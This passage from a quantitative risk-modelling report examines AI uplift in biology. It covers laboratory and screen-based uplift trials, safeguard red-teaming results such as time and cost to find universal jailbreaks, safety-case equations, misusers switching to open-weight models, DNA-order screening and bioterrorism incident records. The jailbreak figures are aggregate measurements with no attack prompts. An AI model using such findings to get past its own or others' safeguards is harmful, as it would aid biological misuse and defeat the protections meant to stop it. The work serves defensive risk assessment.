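Hong and colleagues planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Experts and forecasters surveyed before the results had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were far lower, which reduced the trial's power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists. The researchers calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% to detect a tripling. At a baseline of 6.6%, tripling the odds raises the success rate to about 17%, so the trial had roughly a one-in-four chance of failing to detect even an 11-point gain.

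The table shows how many people each group would need for 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level in a two-sided test. The formula is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the success rate with it. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and requires 5% to 25% more people in these examples.

| Success without AI → with AI | People per group |
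|---|---|
| 20% → 40% | 79 |
| 1% → 11% | 85 |
| 5% → 15% | 137 |
| 5% → 10% | 431 |
| 5% → 7.1% (1.42 times) | about 2,000 |
| 1% → 2% | about 2,300 |

The number of participants a trial needs depends most on the size of the gap it is meant to detect, because halving the gap quadruples the number. A trial twice as large as Active Site's could detect a 10-point gain fairly reliably. Confirming the effect that Hong and colleagues consider most likely would take about 4,000 people, more than any laboratory has room for.

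An easier task would help, because more people would finish it and the same ratio would produce a larger gap. But it would also be less like the work an attacker would have to do. Counting intermediate steps is a compromise that produces more data from each participant, but it assumes that someone who gets further in eight weeks is also more likely to finish eventually.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task, which took about three days, was to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with an AI model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with AI and three without.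 If AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the results do not show what anyone could have done alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift trials. They would rather record in detail where people fail and how AI helps them past that point. They recommend tasks that divide into independent segments, so that a person who fails at one can still attempt the next.

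Close observation of ten people cannot supply the number a risk model needs. Participants also differ in medical trials, which deal with this by recruiting more people. But the argument for close observation is stronger when the aim is to predict real-world results from a trial. A ratio of 1.42 applies to one set of people, tasks and models, while an explanation of why AI helped, or failed to, gives some basis for predicting what would happen with others. The segmented design helps with both the number and the explanation, because it shows how the chance of passing each stage depends on having passed the one before.

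### Why novices did better at a screen

Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, got a very different result with models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

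The average gain of 4.16 may be a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. The paper also describes a roughly fourfold gain on one set of questions as the most extreme case, and an average should not exceed the extreme. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a person's share of correct answers from 10% to 32%, or from 40% to 73%.

The trial also had few participants. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who could program, did the longer coding and design tasks, usually one each. Because the ten answered many questions, the results give a precise estimate of their own performance, but a less precise one for novices in general. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to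 30 minutes per question.

Even with these reservations, the gain is much larger than anything in the Active Site trial. Both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the choice of models cannot explain the difference. The main reason is probably what the participants had to produce. Tasks done at a screen require an answer, which the model can often write unaided. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a novice could do well by copying. Laboratory work requires a living culture or a purified sample, so the user must turn the advice into hand movements, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help.

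Scoring widens the gap further, because a participant who answers six questions out of ten gets credit for six, while one who completes two core tasks out of three counts as a failure in Active Site's main outcome. If AI raises the chance of success at every stage except one that depends on a skill it cannot teach, a test that scores stages separately will show a large gain, but a test of the whole job may show none.

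The two results therefore belong in different places in a misuse risk model. The screen-based result concerns knowledge and design, so it may be relevant to the quality of an attacker's plans, but it does not justify multiplying Righetti's figure for laboratory success by four.

### Missing skill or wrong advice

Biologists often attribute such results to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing a task and struggle to put into words. If novices fail because they lack this knowledge, better text from more capable models will help them only a little.

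The trial offers some support for this view. Participants in both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model. Those with AI thought it less useful after eight weeks than after two, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped. But cell culture, the task on which AI appeared to help most, depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, and 55% of novices managed it without AI. AI gave no advantage in final success on DNA assembly, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials.

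Transcripts of participants' conversations with the models suggest that bad advice was another cause. Hong and colleagues found that models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the transcripts in more depth for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. When they compared models, one from 2026 recommended the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where one from mid-2025 had recommended the wrong ones.

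This makes the trial's result less likely to hold for later models, because developers can correct wrong advice in the next model, whereas a lack of manual skill would persist through many generations. We can't tell from the transcripts how many more people would have succeeded with correct advice, because they might have failed at a later stage. But the transcripts do give a reason to expect that repeating the trial with current models would show a larger effect.

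How much larger is hard to judge, because current models also make mistakes in this kind of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether AI systems can plan complete DNA assembly projects. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. With ten attempts at each of those 50 tasks, it solved 36. Typically, a failed plan was nearly right but contained an error that an experienced molecular biologist would have caught. Failures rarely came from gaps in basic biology knowledge.

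Ten attempts are useful only to someone who can tell which one is correct. An expert may recognise the good plan by reading it, whereas a novice may have to try several in the laboratory, spending days or weeks on each. The same model could therefore give much more uplift to a trained person than to a beginner. The planning problems in this benchmark are harder than Active Site's assembly task, which the researchers had simplified, so the benchmark scores do not contradict the improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues found.

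### From the trial to the parameter

To use the trial in Righetti's model, an analyst has to extrapolate from undergraduates making a harmless virus in 2025 to would-be attackers making a dangerous one with whatever AI they have. Each difference could change the estimate, and several could either raise or lower it.

The participants were younger and less educated than Righetti's STEM graduates, and they worked for hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. An attacker who had committed to months of effort would probably try harder. Greater effort would raise success rates both with and without AI, so its effect on the ratio between them is unclear.

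Participants also had to work alone. They could read online forums but not post questions or email anyone for help. A real attacker could do both, or work in a small group, which Righetti's model allows. Human help would probably raise the baseline and leave less for AI to add.

The comparison group had no AI at all, which suits a study of what AI as a whole contributes. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare it with the tools people already have, which now include earlier AI models. The effect of one more release could be smaller than the trial's estimate even if the total effect of AI has grown.

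Time is another difference. The 39 sessions totalled 156 hours, about one month of full-time work, and participants were not allowed to study the tasks outside them. With more time, some participants in both groups who failed would have succeeded. The AI group might have pulled ahead, since it had generally got further, or the internet group might have caught up, as it partly did on the second attempt at Los Alamos.

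AI could also help attackers by saving them time. Righetti's perseverance estimate implies that the number of would-be attackers who persist to the end of a job is inversely proportional to its length. If AI cut the time needed by a fifth, 25% more people would reach the end, even if it didn't improve their skill. The trial found a time saving only for cell culture. It found no significant saving for the core tasks together, but with only nine finishers it had little chance of detecting one.

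The trial's tasks were easier than a real attempt. Active Site describes the harmless virus in the trial as simpler to make than influenza, which Righetti's definition uses as its standard of difficulty. Participants also had a laboratory ready for use and did not have to connect the separate tasks into one project. Righetti's laboratory factor assumes that the person has the equipment, so the ready-made laboratory does not affect the comparison. Because of the other simplifications, the real rate of laboratory success within the same period is probably well below 6.6%. The trial is compatible with his 1% figure but cannot confirm it.

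A trial in which participants type questions into a chatbot would miss any uplift attackers get from AI agents that operate software for them. Some biological design work needs specialised software, which agents can increasingly run. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents. The agents were good at naming a suitable tool for a given function, less good when the question described a realistic project, and inconsistent when they ran the software themselves. Adding biological detail to the instructions did not reliably improve their work.

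The trial measured both how good the AI was and how well participants used it. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have used one to suggest what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than assisted novices, which also suggests that people left much of the available help unused. Someone who had used AI daily for years might gain more than the trial's participants.

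Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants who used AI more did better at cell culture, but this is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. People who were already struggling may have asked it more questions, which would hide a benefit. Randomly assigning some participants to several weeks of training with AI would give stronger evidence.

The age of the models also matters. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and participants got access to two of them in its last weeks. By late 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial using 2026 models.

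### People with training

There also appears to be no public laboratory trial of trained scientists or of teams. This gap is the more important one in Righetti's model, because biologists with doctorates account for most of the baseline risk. His assumption that AI would double their laboratory success rate, from 20% to 40%, is not based on a trial. That doubling would add about three times as much to the annual chance of an epidemic as a doubling among STEM graduates.

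The direction of the effect on experts is also harder to guess. They already know much of what AI could tell them, so they have less room to improve. But they ask better questions and can recognise bad advice, and trouble with both was a large part of what held the novices back.

A trial of biologists could be fairly small because their baseline is higher. The table above gives 79 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. The number could be lower still if each person did two tasks, one with AI and one without, because each person would serve as their own comparison. Zhang and colleagues used this design for their ten non-scientists. The two tasks must be equally difficult, and half the participants should start with AI so that practice on the first task does not favour either condition.

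Recruitment is the obstacle, because few scientists can leave their jobs for eight weeks and a biologist may already have done any standard task the researchers choose. In his post for METR, Righetti adds that success is harder to define for novel research than for an established procedure, and that studies of dual-use research, which could be used for harm as well as good, need closer oversight. He still thinks such trials are feasible and wants pilots to begin now.

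### How far the trial moves the estimate

The trial's effect on the model depends on whether an analyst applies the result as a ratio or as a gain in percentage points. Righetti's baseline for STEM graduates is 1%, much lower than the 6.6% in the trial. Multiplying 1% by a ratio of 2.62 gives 2.62%, while adding 7 points gives 8%. The table changes only the laboratory success of STEM graduates and keeps all of Righetti's other point values at baseline.

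| Effect carried over | Laboratory success | Annual chance of an epidemic, all groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.17% |
| 1.42 times (pooled estimate for one task) | 1.4% | 0.19% |
| 2.62 times (upper end of the interval) | 2.6% | 0.24% |
| 7 points (upper end of the score interval) | 8% | 0.45% |
| 10 points (Righetti's scenario) | 11% | 0.57% |

The ratio seems the better choice. On a harder task, fewer people are close to succeeding, so the same amount of help should enable fewer of them to succeed. A gain of 7 percentage points would require AI to help a large share of people who were nowhere near success. But the ratio could itself be higher on a harder task if AI removes several separate obstacles and each removal multiplies the chance of success. The trial shows no sign of that, since the estimated ratio is slightly lower for the three core tasks together than for one. A fivefold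 gain would raise the total to 0.33%. That is close to the doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak that forecasters associated with such a result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

A larger trial of the same kind would remove only part of the remaining uncertainty. The interval around the estimate of 1.42, converted to 90%, spans a factor of about 2.9. If an analyst is 90% confident that the ratio for real attackers with current models is between a third of the trial's ratio and three times it, that adds a ninefold range. The rule for combining independent lognormal factors then gives a total range of about 11.5-fold. A trial with four times as many participants would cut this to about 9.6-fold, and an infinitely large one would cut it to ninefold.

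The assumed factor of three is only an illustration, but whenever uncertainty about how well the results transfer is larger than the statistical error, researchers would learn more by changing the trial's conditions than by repeating it with more people. They could give some participants a current model and others an older one, extend the time for a randomly chosen half, or recruit people with laboratory experience. Each change would test one of the assumptions an analyst now has to make to estimate the parameter from the trial.

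## Safeguard tests and the chance that a misuser is stopped

Participants in the Active Site trial used AI models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, and Righetti's AI scenario also assumes no further safeguards. Misusers of a released model would face safeguards, so a misuse risk model also needs a parameter for the share of misusers they stop.

Companies can combine safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, checking users' identities, banning suspicious accounts and repairing weaknesses as they learn of them. In safeguard red-teaming, authorised testers check how well these safeguards work by trying to get harmful answers from the model. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is one that works for a wide range of harmful requests.

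### What a red team measures

Most published results measure the effort needed to get past safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

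The fortyfold difference depends partly on what was public at the time. The earlier system had a known weakness, while the later one required a new jailbreak. If someone had already published that jailbreak, the later test might also have taken minutes. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

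The effort needed to get past safeguards also varies by subject. AISI often found it much lower for requests outside biology, so an analyst cannot use a result from biology tests in a model of cybercrime. By May 2026, AISI's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

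For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models. It estimated what an attacker with the same tools would pay to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for the weakest model and under $300 for another. For the other two, FAR.AI found no such jailbreak and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It calls its results a floor, because it tested only some kinds of attack and assumed a low-effort attacker.

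A red team can also report the share of harmful requests that the model answers. This figure doesn't measure the share of misusers the model helps because, as AISI warns, an answer may be inaccurate or of no use to a novice. In the Active Site trial, for example, the models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences.

None of these figures measures the detection rate, the share of misuse that the company would notice. Detection could matter more than refusal, because a company can ban a misuser or report them to the police. But a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack, and a monitor flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers would have to find 99 misusers among about 100,000 flagged accounts.

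### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose a tester draws 300 harmful requests at random from a large collection and the safeguards block them all. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below about 1%. The upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

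The calculation is correct, but it applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test requests, and a misuser looks for a request that works. Suppose one in 10,000 phrasings always gets past the safeguards and the rest never do. The average failure rate is then 0.01%, and 300 random tests would miss the weakness 97% of the time. A misuser who finds it can phrase every later request the same way, so the failure rate for that person is 100%.

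Repetition helps the misuser even without such a weak spot. If a safeguard fails on 1% of independent attempts, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of only 6.7% per attempt would produce that result. Attempts usually aren't independent, because attackers learn from each one that fails, and because some requests may fail however often someone repeats them.

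For a determined adversary, it is better to count the people searching for a jailbreak than the requests they send. If ten skilled testers each search for 40 hours and none finds a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would find one in that time is 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 testers, if none succeeded. A bounty programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, can attract that many people, but it supports this calculation only if the company records how many tried and for how long.

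If one person finds a way past a safeguard and shares it, everyone else may be able to use it. If 1,000 people search independently and each has a 0.5% chance of success, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. A company's risk then depends on how quickly it notices and repairs the weakness. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, therefore recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly after release.

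### From hours of effort to a risk estimate

A company can use these results in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, the company argues that the model is not capable enough to help with serious misuse. In a control case, the company accepts that the model is capable enough and argues that safeguards keep the risk low. A control case needs much more evidence about misusers, and AISI recommends that developers state at the outset which misusers they have in mind and let third parties collect or review the evidence.

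*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a control case for a hypothetical developer. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-team member tries to get the model to answer them. This gives a curve for each tester relating hours spent to requests answered. Answers score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

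When testers in the main test would have lost an account, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty. It does not actually ban them, because bans would leave them little time to search. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account despite the identity checks. Testers cannot try illegal ways of getting one, so Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for those.

The developer then puts the curves into a risk model:

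annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The remaining term, p(t), is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer calculates the risk with the protected AI system and subtracts the risk without it. (The printed formula for the risk without AI contains the success curve for the unprotected system, evidently a slip.)

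Safeguards enter through p(t), because they make each stage of the work take longer:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day to an unprotected system, and E(r) is the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. Under this equation, safeguards delay the misuser without changing their eventual chance of success.

The shape of E(r) matters a great deal, as a new example with hypothetical numbers shows. Suppose an attempt takes 60 eight-hour working days with an unprotected model and involves 100 requests. The table shows what share of those who would have finished would give up because of the extra time, using Righetti's estimate that half of would-be attackers give up with each doubling of the time.

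| What the misuser has to do | Extra working days | Share who give up |
|---|---|---|
| Find one universal jailbreak in 7 hours, like AISI's expert | 0.9 | 1% |
| Find one in 70 hours | 8.8 | 13% |
| Spend half a day on each request | 50 | 45% |
| Find ten, at 70 hours each, because the company keeps repairing them | 87.5 | 59% |

A jailbreak that takes an expert a full day to find adds little delay to a three-month project if it keeps working. Repairing jailbreaks makes a much larger difference. But to stop 95% of misusers through delay alone, safeguards would have to add 1,140 working days. A safeguard that stops that many must work in some other way, for example because most novices can't find a jailbreak at all or because the company catches them. Clymer and colleagues count only the time that safeguards add, and acknowledge that some of their simplifying assumptions are false.

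Clymer and colleagues intend those assumptions to be cautious. For example, they want testers who are more skilled than a typical novice, receive bonuses for success and own no shares in the company. Caution suits a safety case, which has to show that risk is below a threshold, but a risk model needs a central estimate and an interval. Cautious values also compound. Suppose risk is the product of five independent lognormal parameters, each with a 95th percentile three times its median. Multiplying the five 95th percentiles gives 243 times the median risk, but the 95th percentile of the risk is about 12 times the median. Clymer and colleagues recognise that an evaluation this cautious could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

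Their model can also show how quickly a developer has to respond. In one simulation with illustrative values, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who can respond within one month would act in time. The developer has this time because the attack takes months to prepare. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to make such a case for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which probably include many cyberattacks.

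Another limitation of the equation is that it assumes novices keep using the protected system however long it takes to get answers. With very strong safeguards, the equation can therefore give attackers a lower chance of success with the AI system than without it, when in reality they would stop using it. An analyst can correct this by taking, for each amount of time, the higher of the chance of success with the protected system and the chance with the best alternative, which may be another company's model.

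### Misusers who switch to another model

Let s be the share of misusers whom a safeguard stops from using the protected model, and q the share of those people who switch to an unprotected model that is just as helpful. The share stopped overall is:

s × (1 − q)

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.475 | 0.095 |
| s = 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.495 | 0.099 |

If half of the stopped misusers switch, raising s from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the failures of the company's own safeguard by four fifths, but it raises the overall share of misusers who get no help only from 0.475 to 0.495. By contrast, raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 at s = 0.95 reduces that share from 0.855 to 0.095.

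In Righetti's scenario, AI causes 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. If the safeguard prevents these deaths in proportion to the share it stops, the improvement in s prevents 240 deaths a year at q = 0.5. Moving q from one extreme value to the other changes the number of deaths prevented by 9,120 a year. Preventing 240 deaths is worth about $2 billion at the American government's value of a life, so the improvement could easily justify its cost. But another year of testing that narrowed s from a range of 0.95 to 0.99 to a single value would hardly change the estimate of total risk.

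It could still change the choice between two safeguards. If q and the intent rate are the same for both, neither affects that choice, so the company should study s. But a government deciding whether to rely on such safeguards or spend the money on barriers elsewhere needs to know q.

The formula assumes that a misuser who switches to another model gets the same uplift from it. If the other model gives only a fraction v of that uplift, the safeguard removes s × (1 − q × v) of the added risk, so it removes more when the alternative is less helpful. With s = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the safeguard removes about 52% of the added risk if the alternative is half as helpful, and 9.5% if it is equally helpful.

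### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models are the most obvious alternatives, because anyone can download their parameters, run them privately and remove their safeguards, and developers cannot repair or withdraw the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares open-weight models with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

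The gap gives defenders time to prepare. AISI mentions the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the moment when defenders know of a dangerous capability and the moment when misusers can easily use it. To see what the buffer is worth, suppose that q is 0.1 until an equally capable open-weight model appears and 0.9 afterwards. With s = 0.95, a safeguard on the closed model would have the following average effect over two years:

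| Lag of open-weight models | Average share of misusers stopped |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.22 |
| 7 months | 0.32 |
| 10 months | 0.41 |

If the assumed values of q are right, a shorter lag reduces protection much more than a better safeguard could increase it. At a four-month lag, raising s to 0.99 would increase the average by less than one percentage point.

These measurements do not apply to biology. AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities, or to predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. The broader comparisons in AISI's trends report, based on outside data, put the general gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months. Even an exact figure for biology would only show when a good alternative becomes available, not how many misusers would use it.

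There are reasons to expect q to be high. Cost is unlikely to deter anyone, since AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs $1.19 with one open-weight model and about $85 with the older closed models it used for comparison. A misuser also does not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up if another company's current model has weak safeguards, and the hundredfold range in FAR.AI's results suggests that some do. FAR.AI expects a refused attacker to try several models, but it tested the models, not how attackers behave. However, some misusers may not know which alternatives are good, and others may give up or attract attention while looking.

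An experiment could measure part of this. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless task, make the protected model refuse to help, and record how many find another model and how well they then do the task. This would provide good evidence on v and on people's ability to switch. It would provide weaker evidence on attackers' willingness to switch, because volunteers have neither a terrorist's motivation nor a reason to fear the police. Volunteers might therefore switch more or less often than attackers would.

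Developers can also change q. If several leading models have weak safeguards, the first company to improve achieves little, because misusers can move to the others. The effect is much larger when the last company improves, since misusers then have no alternative left. A company that looks only at its own effect may therefore conclude that safeguards are pointless, although all the companies together could stop most misusers. Open-weight developers have fewer options. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and AISI found in 2026 that this filtering worked in open-weight protein models but that further training by users might undo it.

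### Barriers outside the model

A misuser who switches models still faces other barriers to operational success, such as DNA order screening and police detection. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the American standards agency, notes that existing controls on physical materials may matter much more for real-world risk than the AI model does.

With official permission, auditors can test DNA-order screening by placing harmless orders that suppliers ought to stop and counting how many suppliers would fill them. If 40 suppliers chosen at random all stop the order, the 95% upper bound on the share that would fill it is about 7%. An average is again misleading, because a refused buyer can try another supplier. But there are far fewer suppliers than ways to phrase a request to a chatbot, so auditors could aim to test every known supplier. They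 should also record whether suppliers report refused orders, since a report may stop a buyer who would otherwise keep trying.

Nobody can test police detection in the same way. The police don't know how many plots they have missed, so they cannot calculate the share they detect. Testers posing as terrorists would know that they faced no prison sentence and might take different risks. NIST notes that realistic imitation of malicious actors may be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. An exercise can show how the police respond when a supplier or an AI company reports someone, but not how often they would notice a plotter whom nobody reports. Modellers have to rely on expert judgement for that number.

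An audit of DNA screening would therefore reduce only part of the uncertainty about operational success. Righetti's interval for STEM graduates spans a sevenfold range. If screening, the police and the difficulties of an improvised laboratory contributed equally to that range, knowing the effect of screening exactly would narrow it to about fivefold. The interval for the group's annual risk would shrink only from 675-fold to about 610-fold.

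The audit could be much more useful than this suggests, because it can lead directly to a fix. If auditors find a supplier that fills orders without checking them, the supplier or its regulator can correct the problem without knowing how many people would have exploited it.

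## Incident records and the number of people who would try

An estimate of total risk, unlike a repair to DNA screening, depends on how many people would try to attack. Righetti's intent rates are 0.3 per million people a year for biologists with doctorates, 0.03 for STEM graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. Together these rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, three quarters of them from the last group.

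### How Righetti arrived at the rates

He compares four kinds of evidence, which disagree by several orders of magnitude.

| Evidence | Attempts per million people per year | How Righetti treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases of people seeking biological agents | 0.01 (STEM graduates) | Estimate |
| Plots to kill American presidents | 0.1 | Estimate, by comparison |
| Number of people with extreme beliefs | 0.00002 to 0.01 | Lower limit |
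| Survey of experts and forecasters | 0.01 to 100 (STEM graduates), 1 to 100 (biologists) | Upper limit |

The past cases come partly from a University of Maryland database of plots and attacks by non-state groups with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Righetti finds 48 cases there of individuals who pursued a biological agent between 1993 and 2024. All but 13 of these cases involved only toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. Rose Hadshar, a researcher he thanks, separately judged which past perpetrators would have tried to cause a pandemic if biology had made it feasible. She found one strong case and six possible ones since 1970, which she counts as about 2.5 cases in total. Righetti settles on two cases in 30 years.

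He then divides two cases by 200 million person-years, which looks like the wrong denominator. It matches the 6.5 million American STEM graduates in his model, followed for 30 years, but the cases come from all over the world. With the 20 million graduates he assumes worldwide, the rate would be about 0.003 per million person-years. The cases also fit the model poorly, because it excludes groups of more than five and Hadshar's list consists of organisations, including al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

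Even if both problems were fixed, two cases would be a weak basis for an estimate. If cases occur independently at a constant rate, a count of two gives a 90% interval for the expected count of 0.36 to 6.3, a factor of 18 from chance alone. Reclassifying a single case would change the estimate by half.

Comparisons with other kinds of violence draw on more data. Six commercial pilots have attempted murder-suicide with their aircraft since 1970, or about one attempt per 3 million pilots a year. Public mass shootings in the United States occur at a rate of one per 66 million adults a year. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is more than ten times rarer than either, but that factor is his own judgement, and better records of pilots or shootings would not improve it. He relies most on a comparison with plots against presidents, which he seems to have counted twice.

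To estimate the number of attempts from beliefs, Righetti starts with the number of Americans whose beliefs might justify an epidemic, which he infers partly from the size of online forums. He multiplies this by the share who accept violence, the share of those who act in a given year, and the share who would choose this kind of attack. The median result is one attempt every ten years in the United States, with an interval from seven months to 180 years. He expects this method to underestimate the rate because it omits people who act without an ideology.

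Two survey respondents gave answers implying that one person in a thousand would try, which he calls absurd. His final rates therefore give more weight to the past cases and comparisons. The history offers some support for his assumption that biologists have a higher rate than STEM graduates. Binder (2025) summarizes the Maryland data in *Foundational Datasets* and finds that sophisticated biological work is extremely rare and limited to criminal cases involving insiders.

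### What the case collections contain

An older collection, *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998, revised until 2001), from the American National Defense University, covers only biological agents but goes back to 1900. Carus examined 269 allegations from the twentieth century that terrorists, criminals or covert state agents had taken an interest in biological agents, and could confirm 180 of them.

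| Confirmed activity | Terrorist | Criminal | Other or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Showed interest | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 |

More than three quarters of the confirmed cases are threats or hoaxes, which are weak evidence of how often people would sustain a month of effort. Among the five terrorist groups that used or tried to use an agent, Carus could verify human illness in only one case, a cult in Oregon that contaminated salad bars in 1984. He does find abundant evidence that some people have wanted to kill on a large scale, though they lacked the ability.

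The trend in such records can depend on how hard someone has searched for cases. In the early stages of Carus's research, only three of 12 terrorist cases dated from the 1990s. After more work, 19 of 27 did, and he concluded that interest was growing. In the Maryland database, by contrast, ideologically motivated events have generally declined since about 2000. One of the database's peaks, in 1998, comes from 22 events that the Chinese government attributed to a single group. Chinese authorities reported only two other events from 1990 to 2024.

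Binder counts 593 events in that period, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of the attacks involved a biological agent, and all of those since 2011 have used toxins. Individuals account for 14% of all events and small independent cells for another 8%, so most of the database concerns larger organisations than those in Righetti's model.

The Maryland researchers use only public sources, and they regularly add old cases that have just come to light. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) described what appears to be an earlier version, with 517 events up to 2017. No year after 2017 had more than ten events. If the criteria stayed the same, at least six of the 76 events added since then must be older ones that the researchers had missed.

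Many other incidents may never become public. For the poison ricin, Righetti finds about eight American incidents in the public record this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some of the experts he spoke to felt strongly that the true figure was above ten a year. That would mean the public hears of about one case in 30. Nobody knows whether the same ratio holds for people interested in contagious viruses. Even a completed attack could be missing from the record because, as Carus notes, nearly all bioterrorists try to conceal that an outbreak was deliberate.

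The events also come in clusters. Binder traces the three main surges in attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and the Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. A few leaders' decisions can therefore produce dozens of entries, so the 593 events contain far less information about intent than 593 independent choices would. A 35-year average is also a poor guide to any single year, since one ideology or one widely reported attack can change the rate. Such shifts are hard to foresee. Righetti cites evidence that even COVID-19 did not make al-Qaeda or the Islamic State noticeably more interested in biological weapons.

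For these reasons, studying the cases already in the database more closely would probably help more than adding new ones. Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do, and recommends research on how terrorists choose their weapons. For the intent rate, it would help to know how long each person kept trying and whether they considered a contagious agent and rejected it.

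### What a quiet decade adds

Righetti estimates that about 0.01 attacks a year get as far as the release of a virus, with a 90% interval from 0.001 to 0.08. This is much lower than the number of attempts because most people would fail in the laboratory or be stopped. If attacks occur independently at a rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

exp(−λT)

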